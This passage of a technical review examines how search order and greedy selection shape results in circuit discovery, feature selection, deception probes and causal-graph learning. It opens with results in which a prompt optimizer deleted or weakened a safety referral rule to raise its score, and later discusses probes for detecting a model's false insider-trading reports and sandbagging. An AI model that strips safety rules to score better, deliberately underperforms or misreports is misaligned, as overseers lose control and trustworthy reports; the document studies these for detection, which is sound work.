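| Treatment of the rule | Candidate prompts that changed or deleted it | Test cases where the model obeyed it |
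|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0% | 96.5% |
| Optimizer free to edit it | 98.2% | 0% |
| Optimizer told not to edit it | 72.8% | 1.4% |
| Optimizer unable to edit it | 0% | 66.8% |

The optimizer did not change the other rules, including the safety instructions, because obeying them did not lower the score. Even when it could not edit the referral rule, its changes to the surrounding text made the model obey that rule less often. Developers therefore need to test whether the model still follows a safety rule after other parts of the prompt have changed, even if the rule's own wording is protected.

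## Selecting features one at a time

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals to predict something about its output, such as whether the output is deceptive. A model has thousands of these signals, and a probe that uses all of them can learn coincidental patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore often limit the probe to a short list of signals, which they commonly build with a greedy method.

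### Forward selection and backward elimination

Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries every remaining candidate alongside the features it already has, and adds the one that gives the best predictions. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) uses it to cut a benchmark down to a few tasks, and writes the step as

q* = argmax R²(S ∪ {q}), over all q not in S,

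where S is the set selected so far and R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictor explains, here on examples left out of the fitting. This is best-improvement search, so the order of the columns matters only when two candidates tie.

Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes them one at a time. One version drops the least useful feature at each step. Another goes down the list and drops any feature whose removal worsens the score by less than a set amount. This second version is the same deletion loop used in circuit pruning.

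### A good first choice that leads to a poor pair

Suppose the target is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has variance 1. A third feature, x₃, equals y plus independent noise with variance 0.5. The task is to choose two features.

| Features | R² |
|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ alone | 0.50 |
| x₃ alone | 0.80 |
| x₃ with x₁ or x₂ | 0.83 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.00 |

Forward selection takes x₃ first because it is the best single feature. It then adds x₁ or x₂ and scores 0.83, although the best pair predicts y perfectly. Since x₁ and x₂ tie at the second step, reordering the columns may change which one is added, but every order gives a pair that contains x₃ and scores 0.83. Shuffling the columns as a check would therefore not reveal that a perfect pair exists.

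The loss can be larger. Greedy search picks the noisy feature first whenever its noise variance is below 2, and just below that threshold the greedy pair explains only about 67% of the variance.

Backward elimination gets this example right if it drops the least useful feature first. Removing x₃ from the full set doesn't change the score, while removing x₁ or x₂ lowers it by 0.17. Forward selection would also end with x₁ and x₂ if it could add a third feature and then remove one, because x₃ adds nothing once x₁ and x₂ are both present.

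The guarantee for greedy addition requires diminishing returns, which don't hold here because x₁ adds 0.03 when only x₃ is already selected but 0.17 when both x₂ and x₃ are. Das and Kempe (2011), cited in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), proved weaker guarantees for such cases.

### When column order decides which feature survives

Backward elimination by threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose the target has a variance of 1, and features a and b each equal the target plus independent noise, with variance 0.02 for a and 0.03 for b. Together they explain 98.8% of the target's variance, while a alone explains 98.0% and b alone explains 97.1%. The loop drops any feature whose removal lowers the explained variance by less than two percentage points.

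When two features are interchangeable, the loop drops whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, as it does with interchangeable circuit components. Shuffling the columns would reveal this immediately, although the choice hardly affects the predictions. The mistake in the three-feature example loses 17 points, and shuffling does not reveal it.

A near-duplicate matters more when people treat the list as an explanation. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes a detector for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The detector is a single classifier fitted to a selected set of internal features, and the paper takes the nonzero weights to show how much each feature contributes. The weights describe the detector fairly, but using them to describe the model is riskier, because a feature with a weight of zero may carry the same information as one the classifier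 kept.

### Matching pursuit

Refitting a predictor for every candidate takes a lot of computation when there are tens of thousands of them. Matching pursuit is a cheaper greedy method. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use it to describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

1. Find the entry most strongly correlated with the residual, which is the part not yet explained.
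2. Subtract that entry's share from the residual.
3. Repeat until the allowed number of entries is in use.

A variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, recalculates the weights of all selected entries after each choice, so the residual is uncorrelated with every one of them (*Disentangling Hallucinations*, 2026). Plain matching pursuit guarantees this at each step only for the latest entry (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025).

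In the three-feature example, both versions pick x₃ first, with a weight of 0.8, and then x₁ and x₂ in either order. After three steps, the orthogonal version has an R² of 1.00 because it has reduced the weight of x₃ to zero. The plain version has an R² of 0.84 because it still gives x₃ a weight of 0.8, which it can correct only by picking x₃ again.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for an explanation. Researchers train networks called sparse autoencoders to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions out of thousands, hoping that each direction stands for one concept. In this field, "features" usually means these directions.

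One common design, TopK, chooses all the active features at once, so it can include two that are nearly the same. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces this step with matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time, each based on what the earlier ones left unexplained. This path dependence is useful because the method tends to avoid a feature that nearly duplicates an earlier one, which has already accounted for most of it.

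Keeping only one of several similar features is less useful for someone who wants to remove a concept from a model. Autoencoders often split a concept across such features, and removing only one may leave the others working. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) addresses this by taking the top-ranked features and adding the most similar ones from further down the ranking.

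Ties can also affect comparisons between methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests a procedure that picks the probe with the best validation score from a set of autoencoder and ordinary probes. With few training examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the procedure broke ties in favour of autoencoder probes, so it often picked them. These picks resulted from the tie-breaking rule and were not evidence that autoencoder probes were better.

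### A dictionary that depends on what arrives first

Leask and colleagues build their dictionary without training an autoencoder. They start with some common internal states, then go through a stream of text and try to reconstruct each new state from the entries so far. If the error exceeds a threshold, they add the state to the dictionary. This is first-improvement search, and the order in which states arrive directly affects which ones are added.

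Suppose three states are arrows of length 1 at angles of 0°, 20° and 40°, the dictionary starts empty, and each reconstruction may use only one entry. The squared error is 0.12 for arrows 20° apart, which is below the threshold of 0.2, and 0.41 for arrows 40° apart, which is above it. If the 20° arrow arrives first, it can reconstruct both of the others, so the dictionary has one entry. If either of the others arrives first, the final dictionary contains the 0° and 40° arrows. The two dictionaries differ in size and share no entries.

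Leask and colleagues also use these dictionaries to compare models, by measuring the overlap (IoU) between the pieces of text that the entries came from. The overlap was 0.56 to 0.59 between models of the same size trained from different random starts, and 0.46 to 0.47 between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The gap is only about 0.1, so a comparison like this is reliable only if both models receive the text in the same order. Leask and colleagues think that data order "could be very important" and suggest studying it in further work.

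### Choosing features for a deception probe

The strongest case for choosing features one at a time comes from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026). Yoo and Skapars trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. Their candidate features were the 100 principal components of the training data, the directions along which the model's internal states vary most.

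Forward selection then added whichever component most improved the probe's results on the new kind of deception, and stopped when no component raised the score by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. The table shows the probability that a probe gives a deceptive response a higher score than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

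| Features or training data | False reports about insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by forward selection | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Probe trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Forward selection needed only 14 or 15 components on average, and simple rankings did much worse. Choosing the components with the most variance worked far less well on both tasks, and choosing those with the most weight in the original probe did no better than using all of them. Yoo and Skapars also ranked components by their weights in a probe trained on the new data, which worked well for insider trading but did worse than guessing on sandbagging. A component's value depends on which others the probe uses, and a ranking can't reflect that.

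Forward selection used labeled examples of the deception it was supposed to detect, and a real monitor might not have such examples. Yoo and Skapars therefore treat its score as an upper bound. It is not a strict bound, because a greedy search can miss a set of components that scores higher.

The method in the third row needs no such examples. A language model read the texts that activated each component most and least, and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that got the top score both times.

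### Column order in causal graphs

The best measurements of order dependence come from outside AI safety, from programs that learn causal graphs. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and the program infers the arrows from a table of data with one column per variable. Hill climbing, a standard method, scores a graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. It starts with no arrows, and at each step it adds, removes or reverses one arrow, choosing the change that raises the score most.

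This is best-improvement search, so column order should matter only when there are ties, but ties are common. If two variables, A and B, are correlated and have no other arrows, an arrow from A to B fits exactly as well as one from B to A. The direction of the first arrow is always tied in this way, and many programs break the tie by column order. In Hailfinder, a weather network, each of the first eight arrows involved a tie.

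In *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, Kitson and Constantinou (2022) measured the effect on 16 networks with 8 to 109 variables. They generated data from each network, so they knew the true arrows. They changed one thing at a time and recorded the change in F1, a measure of agreement with the true graph that runs from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for datasets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows.

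| Change | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Worst column order to best | +0.412 |
| Alphabetical order to best | +0.215 |
| 100 times as much data | +0.161 |
| A different scoring formula (BIC to BDeu) | +0.028 |
| Five times the penalty for complexity | −0.080 |

(Another passage of the paper gives 0.394 for the first row.) The best order puts causes before effects, which settles every tie correctly, and the worst order is its reverse. Choosing either requires knowing the answer, so the first row shows the range of possible results and exaggerates the effect of an ordinary shuffle. In small samples of 10 to 1,000 rows, the amount of data also mattered more than order. A hundredfold increase in data raised F1 by 0.360, while going from the worst order to the best raised it by 0.166.

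Other algorithms were less sensitive to order. The change from worst to best order was 0.278 for Tabu, a version of hill climbing that can accept a lower score for a few steps to escape a dead end. It was 0.036 for PC-Stable, which uses statistical tests and was designed to remove the effect of order. The ranking of the seven algorithms also depended on the order. Hill climbing came first with the best order, Tabu with alphabetical order, and PC-Stable with the worst order.

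The graphs' fit to the data varied much less than their accuracy, so a good score did not show that a graph's structure was right. Similarly, circuits can perform equally well but contain different edges.

### A stable order

A second study, *Eliminating Variable Order Instability in Greedy Score-Based Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2024), explains how one tie can cause several errors. In the Asia network, a small textbook example about lung disease, alphabetical order makes the second arrow point the wrong way. That error causes the search to turn another arrow the wrong way and then add one that should not exist.

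Their solution is to break ties by an order that depends only on the data. It works as follows:

1. Score each variable on its own, and sort the variables by this score. Settle ties by how well the other variables predict each one, and then by the counts of its values.
2. Run hill climbing twice, breaking ties by this order and then by its reverse.
3. Take whichever graph scores higher and list its variables with causes first.
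4. Run the final search, using this list to break ties.

They tested the method on 17 networks, with 25 random shuffles of the columns, rows and variable names for each network and sample size.

| Algorithm | Average F1 | Standard deviation across shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 0.384 | 0.093 |
| Stable hill climbing | 0.451 | 0.003 |
| Tabu | 0.443 | 0.083 |
| Stable Tabu | 0.498 | 0.004 |

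The first row shows the effect in ordinary use better than the comparison of best and worst orders does. With a standard deviation of 0.093, two random shuffles would typically differ by about 0.1, which is still large compared with most of the other changes in the earlier table.

A stable order doesn't guarantee accurate results. When Kitson and Constantinou used the sorted list in decreasing order without steps 2 and 3, Tabu was just as stable but less accurate than with random column orders (0.424). It scored 0.478 in increasing order. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from choosing a good order rather than from removing the variation.

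The method still falls back on column order when two columns are identical, because the data provide no basis for ranking them. The Hailfinder network contains such a pair, and its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.12 even at 100,000 rows. The variation disappeared when Kitson and Constantinou removed one variable from the network.

### Searching harder from a chosen order

Another approach is to search over the orders themselves. *Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) presents FLOP, a program that does this for continuous data with linear relationships. Given an order, FLOP chooses causes for each variable from the variables that come before it. It uses forward selection to add candidates that improve the score, then backward elimination to remove any that have become unnecessary. It then moves variables to other positions in the order and keeps the moves that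 improve the score.

FLOP's starting order begins with the two most correlated variables, then repeatedly adds the variable that those already listed predict best. This matters most for a long chain of causes, where distant variables are only very weakly correlated. If two distant variables come first in the order, the search may miss the connection between them. On chains of 50 variables, FLOP found the true graph in 72% of runs with this starting order, but was among the worst methods tested with a random one.

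After each search, FLOP restarts by swapping a few pairs of variables in the best order so far and searching again. On Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables, it recovered the true graph in 2% of runs with no restarts, 74% with 20 and 82% with 100. Restarts improved the prompt optimizer in OpenJarvis by only about a point, so their value depends heavily on the problem.

Restarting a search from a slightly changed good order seems to work better than restarting from a random one. On dense networks of 25 variables, FLOP, which makes such small changes, found the true graph in 50% of cases with 100 restarts. BOSS, which FLOP builds on, found it in 4% with 100 completely random restarts, though the two programs also differ in other ways. With 500 restarts, FLOP reached 56%, close to the 58% for an exact method that always finds the best-scoring graph.

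*Consistency Guarantees for Greedy Permutation-Based Causal Inference Algorithms* (Solus, Wang and Uhler, 2017) had already found much the same on smaller networks. It ran a greedy search over orders from one, five or ten starting points. In networks of 10 variables, searches with more starting points consistently recovered the true graph more often. In networks of 8 variables, which are small enough to check all 40,320 orders, the exhaustive search and the greedy search with ten starting points both did better than all the other methods tested.

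### When the best subset is not the best choice

Best-subset search looks for the best-fitting set of all sets of k features. In the three-feature example it finds x₁ and x₂ immediately, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used a solver that can prove it has found the best set without checking each one, though only for small k. To save computation, they first discarded neurons that individually showed little difference between the two classes. The proof therefore covers only the remaining neurons, and a neuron that is useful only in combination could already have been discarded.

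Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared this method with two that need less computation on the practical task of finding autoencoder features that control whether an image generator draws a given object. One alternative ranks the features and keeps as many from the top as a classifier needs. The other removes features in stages, retraining the classifier each time. Baker then used the selected features to remove the object from images or insert it into others, trying several ways to set the strength of the change. Higher scores are better throughout.

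| Task and strength setting | Ranking | Stepwise removal | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, automatic | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Removal, tuned | 0.911 | 0.845 | 0.804 |
| Insertion, automatic | 1.994 | 2.481 | 1.860 |
| Insertion, from automatic removal | 1.570 | 1.760 | 1.411 |
| Insertion, from tuned removal | 2.641 | 2.520 | 1.882 |

Best-subset search came last or tied for last in every row. Baker used only one random seed, so the small differences may be noise, but the results show no sign that the exact search helped. This is probably because it found the best features for recognizing an object, which need not be the best for drawing or erasing one.

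Exhaustive search can also predict worse than forward selection when the data is noisy. Suppose none of the features is related to the target. The correct prediction is then always the average, and any variance the features appear to explain is a coincidence. A closer fit therefore moves the predictions further from the truth. Exhaustive search finds the closest fit for a given number of features, so it predicts at least as badly as forward selection with the same number.

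Real data lies between this case and the noiseless three-feature example. In 2020, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Ryan Tibshirani published a large set of simulations comparing the methods. Best-subset search and forward selection performed similarly in most settings, though best-subset search did better in some with very little noise. With a lot of noise, both tended to do worse than the lasso, which shrinks all the weights towards zero and so relies less on any one choice.

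A search for a causal graph can find one that scores well but is wrong. Wienöbst and colleagues tested the search algorithm FLOP on networks in which a few variables have many connections, with 1,000 rows of data. With 100 restarts, FLOP found a graph that scored at least as well as the true one in 94% of cases, but it found the true graph in only 10%. Most of the failures were therefore due to the score rather than the search.

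### Stability selection

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, looks for features that do not depend on one particular sample. It runs a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that appear in at least a share π of the runs. If there are p features and each run selects q of them on average, the expected number of irrelevant features that get through is at most

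q² / ((2π − 1)p),

provided that the method treats irrelevant features alike and does better than random guessing. With 1,000 features, 20 selected per run and a share of 90%, the limit is half a feature.

Near-duplicates can split the vote, as they can in the certified circuits described earlier, and the final list then contains neither.

The method also cannot correct an early mistake that every run repeats. In the three-feature example, with plenty of data, forward selection picks x₃ first in every half-sample and then x₁ or x₂ about equally often. Stability selection would keep x₃ and discard x₁ and x₂, the two features that make up y.

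## How often order has misled researchers

No survey seems to have rerun a sample of published results under other scan orders, so nobody knows how often order has misled researchers. Such a survey would need each paper's original order, which few papers report. Even fewer papers try more than one order. *LAWFUL* prunes in eight random orders but returns only the smallest circuit, and Acharya and colleagues let their prompt optimizer rearrange sections but don't isolate the effect of doing so. Papers rarely report any kind of stability. Méloux and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that circuits seldom come with uncertainty estimates.

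Replication projects don't show how often search order has misled researchers. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers. Its grading covers data use, experimental design, the consistency of the records and the analysis of the results, but has no heading for search order. A close reproduction would probably copy the original order anyway. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), AI agents replicate ten well-known results that each have an accepted circuit. This can show whether an agent reaches the accepted circuit, but not whether another search order would have led to a different one.

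### The known cases

The closest thing to a rerun comes from genetics. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) repeated a published analysis of yeast genes with the variables in 25 random orders. Maathuis was also the first author of the original analysis. The published result beat chance and fell in the middle of the range of results from the random orders, but some of those orders did no better than guessing.

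| Kind of case | Source and task | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the authors | Conmy and colleagues, induction | One order of heads gave better results; no figures |
| Disclosed by the authors | Conmy and colleagues, toy OR gate | ACDC kept only the head it tested second |
| Found later | O'Neill and Bui, ACDC in general | Order "significantly affects" performance; no figures |
| Found later | Chen and colleagues, ACDC on IOI | 174 edges appeared under every order, 608 under at least one |
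| Found later | Colombo and Maathuis, yeast genes | Accuracy ranged from chance to well above the published result |
| Conclusion withdrawn or reversed | No known case | |

The empty last row is weak evidence that order is harmless, because people find such errors only when they look for them. Whether order matters also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Conmy and colleagues' main result was that ACDC found all five types of component in a circuit that people had already worked out by hand, for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. A different order might replace one attention head with another of the same type, which would not change that conclusion.

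Findings about particular edges are more vulnerable to order effects. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a pronoun task, where the model should complete "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They singled out one MLP partly because it had more incoming edges than any other node in the circuit. Testing the edges in a different order could change that count. The finding may well be right, since other experiments supported the route through that MLP's position in the sentence, but nobody seems to have rerun ACDC on this task in a different order.

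Researchers in this field do correct and withdraw claims, but for reasons other than order. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, reports repeating 102 measurements on a second collection of texts and finding that a pattern in how the model handles line breaks was specific to the first collection, which is data dependence. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list several more corrections, none of which concerns order. In one, Makelov and colleagues showed that altering a model's signals in a certain direction can produce the expected change even if the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction.

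### Speaking of "the circuit"

Researchers who expect a network to contain one circuit for each behaviour have little reason to try a second order. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues looked for this expectation in earlier work. They knew of no paper that stated it as an assumption, but they list six whose wording takes it for granted:

- Cammarata and colleagues (2021), on image models, write repeatedly of "the curve circuit".
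- *Interpretability in the Wild*, on the IOI task, has "discover the circuit" and "uncover the circuit".
- Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC "fully recovers the circuit" of a toy model.
- Kramár and colleagues (2024) investigate "the circuit underlying multiple-choice question-answering".
- Hanna and colleagues (2024) search for "the circuit responsible for computing this task".
- Marks and colleagues (2024) describe "the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase".

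Chen and colleagues also cite the paper that introduced Edge Pruning, a method meant to find "the subset" of a model's graph most relevant to a behaviour.

Researchers who write "the circuit" may simply mean the one under discussion, so the phrase is weak evidence that they assume only one exists. Examples picked to illustrate a habit also can't show how common it is. The way researchers score their tools is better evidence. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC's edges matched circuits that people had found earlier, so an equally good circuit made of other edges would have counted as a mistake.

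Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that an ablation doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. None had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly show one. The evidence therefore rests on the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose by hand and one person coded.

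Some recent work is more careful not to treat one circuit as the only one, as the title of *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* suggests. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still uses published circuits as a reference for four language tasks, but its criterion allows different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour.

### Changing the ablation

The effect of ablation choices is much better documented than the effect of order. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders took others' published circuits and changed only how they measured faithfulness. They identify six choices a researcher has to make, such as whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and what to replace the original signal with. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination of these choices.

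*Interpretability in the Wild* had reported that its IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. That test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, and took account of the word positions at which each head belonged to the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the score depended on each of these details:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it, to a median well above 100%.
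- Using signals from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every word position lowered it.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised it.

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The edge version's result is the most worrying, because the original hypothesis was about specific edges at specific positions.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

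Another circuit, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when the replacement signals came from another prompt, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues accept that the original conclusion still holds.

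Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two rival methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs and found that none fully recovered the known circuits, but this conclusion did not hold up. One of the programs computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One edge in its transformer carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that signal with one from another prompt changes nothing, so a search that ablates this way drops the edge. But Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by setting signals to zero, which destroys the position information, so that circuit included the edge.

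Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the correct answer, and adapted the two rival methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had already reported this result for ACDC when its search used zero ablation. The apparent failure came from a mismatch between the two ablations and had nothing to do with scan order.

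Miller and colleagues also released AutoCircuit, a library for finding and testing circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used AutoCircuit for its ACDC runs, and the library also made a much larger test of analytic choices possible.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including the system's general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuits could supply this information, and whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they studied the same model with the same tool but chose different defensible settings.

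Mahale fixed the plan before the main runs and took every setting from published software. The runs used GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The plan crossed seven choices: the search method, the ablation, the source of the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, a threshold that determines circuit size, the prompt variant and the random seed. One of the seven search methods crashed in every run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a statement.

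Fixed code generated the statements, so that a language model's variation would not affect the results. Each statement gave the part of the network where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it. Even the loosest version of this rule requires 80% agreement.

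The table shows how often two analyses still disagreed when they had one choice in common.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that disagree | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Search method | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Source of altered prompts | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.09 |

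The seed in Mahale's study only chose which prompts to use, so its tiny effect reflects data dependence. The search methods all score the edges at once, as edge attribution patching does, so they have no scan order. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether order matters.

The reductions also don't measure what happens when an analyst changes only one choice. Suppose a statement reads "early" when choices A and B match and "late" when they differ. Changing A alone always flips the statement. But two analyses that share A still disagree half the time, as often as two picked at random, so fixing A doesn't reduce disagreement. Something like this may be happening here, because the seven reductions add up to only about 25 points. Most of the disagreement disappears only when analysts fix several choices together.

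### Circuit size and the comparison with chance

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with a third of the circuits having just 10. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement falls to an average of 27.5%, or 27.1% if the statement leaves out the size class. At each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, while all the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement.

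Size also affects the overlap between circuits. The median pair shared only 4% of its edges, but the overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one can't exceed 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs combine those two sizes.

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Over the whole sample, the random circuits looked more consistent, with 67.7% of pairs disagreeing. Mahale explains that this is an artefact, because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP in the model and so always leads to the same statement. With size held fixed, 42.3% of random pairs disagreed, against 27.5% of discovered pairs, so the searches do pick up something real. However, their advantage is limited to circuits of up to 200 edges, and between 500 and 2,000 edges the random circuits disagreed less.

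*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that different circuits may still do the same job. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, when chance would give about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give, and separate sets of guesses need not match. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa is low because their few errors fall on different prompts, but circuits that shared a mechanism could also make unrelated mistakes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives more direct evidence on this question by copying internal states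 between prompts, though in other models and on another task.

Mahale acknowledges the study's limits. It covers one small model and one task, and a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026. The threshold rule also removed 78% of the analyses that used one metric and almost none of those that used another, so a metric that made up a quarter of the planned analyses supplied 52% of the results. The 73.2% figure therefore applies only to this grid of settings and does not estimate how often two real analysts would disagree.

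### Order compared with other choices

For circuits, the best available comparison comes from Chen and colleagues' ACDC runs on IOI, which varied both head order and ablation. Changing the ablation altered the circuit more than reordering the heads did. With interchange ablation, circuits from two orders overlapped by an estimated 48% or more. Switching to zero ablation made the circuits about six times larger, so typical circuits from the two ablations can overlap by at most 16%. The gap may be smaller for someone who already uses zero ablation, since order alone could then lower the overlap to as little as 16%.

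Fresh data seems to matter about as much as order, judging by the average overlaps of 37% to 80% in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ from those in the reordering experiment.

How much order matters compared with other factors varies by field. In automated red-teaming, shuffling the requests changed the success rate by about two points in the one test that tried it, while changing the judge can change the rate by more than twenty. In programs that learn causal graphs, switching from the worst column order to the best improved accuracy more than using a hundred times as much data did, at least in large samples.

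## How to test whether a result depends on order

Few published results include enough detail to tell whether a different order would have changed them, but anyone who can rerun the search can find out. Six checks are useful, though each misses some cases.

| Check | What it needs | What it gives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the scan order | A search that someone can rerun with all else fixed | How often each component stays in | Waste that every order leaves behind |
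| Restart elsewhere | Several starting points | The range of results and scores | Good results far from every start |
| Retry removals | The finished circuit | Parts that can still go | Larger removable groups |
| Enumerate a small subproblem | About 20 candidates | Every acceptable subset | Anything outside those candidates |
| Compute a lower bound | A monotonic test | A size that no circuit can beat | Other circuits of the same size |
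| Rescore on fresh data | Examples the search never used | A fair score for the chosen result | Whether another order would do as well |

### Shuffling the scan order

A shuffle test runs the same search many times and changes only the order of the candidates. Many tools use one random seed for everything, so the shuffle usually needs its own seed. Otherwise the test mixes order dependence with seed dependence.

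The researcher also has to decide which orders to allow. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, for example, Chen and colleagues shuffle only the order of heads within a layer when they run ACDC.

The smallest version of the test takes two runs, one in the usual order and one in reverse. If two components are interchangeable, these runs always keep different ones, while two random orders would do so only half the time. Reversal is less useful in the earlier example of the generalist and nine specialists. The loop keeps the specialists only if it tests the generalist first, so both runs miss the specialist circuit unless the generalist is first or last in the list.

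In red-teaming, testing for order dependence means shuffling the list of requests. The number of orders that led to a success on each request is worth recording, along with the average success rate.

### How many orders to try

If an outcome occurs in a fraction p of all possible orders, the probability that n random shuffles all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an outcome that occurs in 10% of orders, this probability is about 12% with 20 shuffles and below 5% with 29.

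| Share of orders that give the outcome | Shuffles needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

*LAWFUL* tests eight orders, which would miss an outcome that occurs in 10% of orders 43% of the time. The eight orders also vary less than they would if the tool shuffled every component, because it shuffles only those it has added since the previous, looser threshold. At three of its thresholds the circuit grew by a single component, so there was only one possible order unless the search had added others and then pruned them.

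Twenty ACDC runs on about 32,000 edges need about 640,000 edge tests, and each test runs the network on every prompt. The runs don't depend on each other, so 20 machines can finish them in the time one run takes.

A coarser graph takes much less compute to test. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapted ACDC to image models and merged the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one. By the edge counts given earlier, the same change would leave GPT-2 small with 2,041 edges, and 20 runs would need about 41,000 tests. However, the circuit would no longer show which head receives a signal.

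### Keep frequencies

The main output of a shuffle test is each component's keep frequency, the share of runs in which it ends up in the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues report such frequencies over repeated runs and classify edges as stable (above 90%), borderline (50% to 90%) or unstable (below 50%).

How often each edge appears across runs is more informative than the number of edges that all runs share. In the ACDC shuffles, the average circuit contained 41% of the 434 edges that varied with the order. The published totals don't show whether each of these edges appeared in about 41% of the circuits, or whether some appeared in nearly all of them and others in very few.

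As the number of runs grows, a keep frequency becomes more precise, whereas the shared count drifts. Using too few runs can still be misleading. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who tries only a few seeds can mistake an overlap of about 20% for stability.

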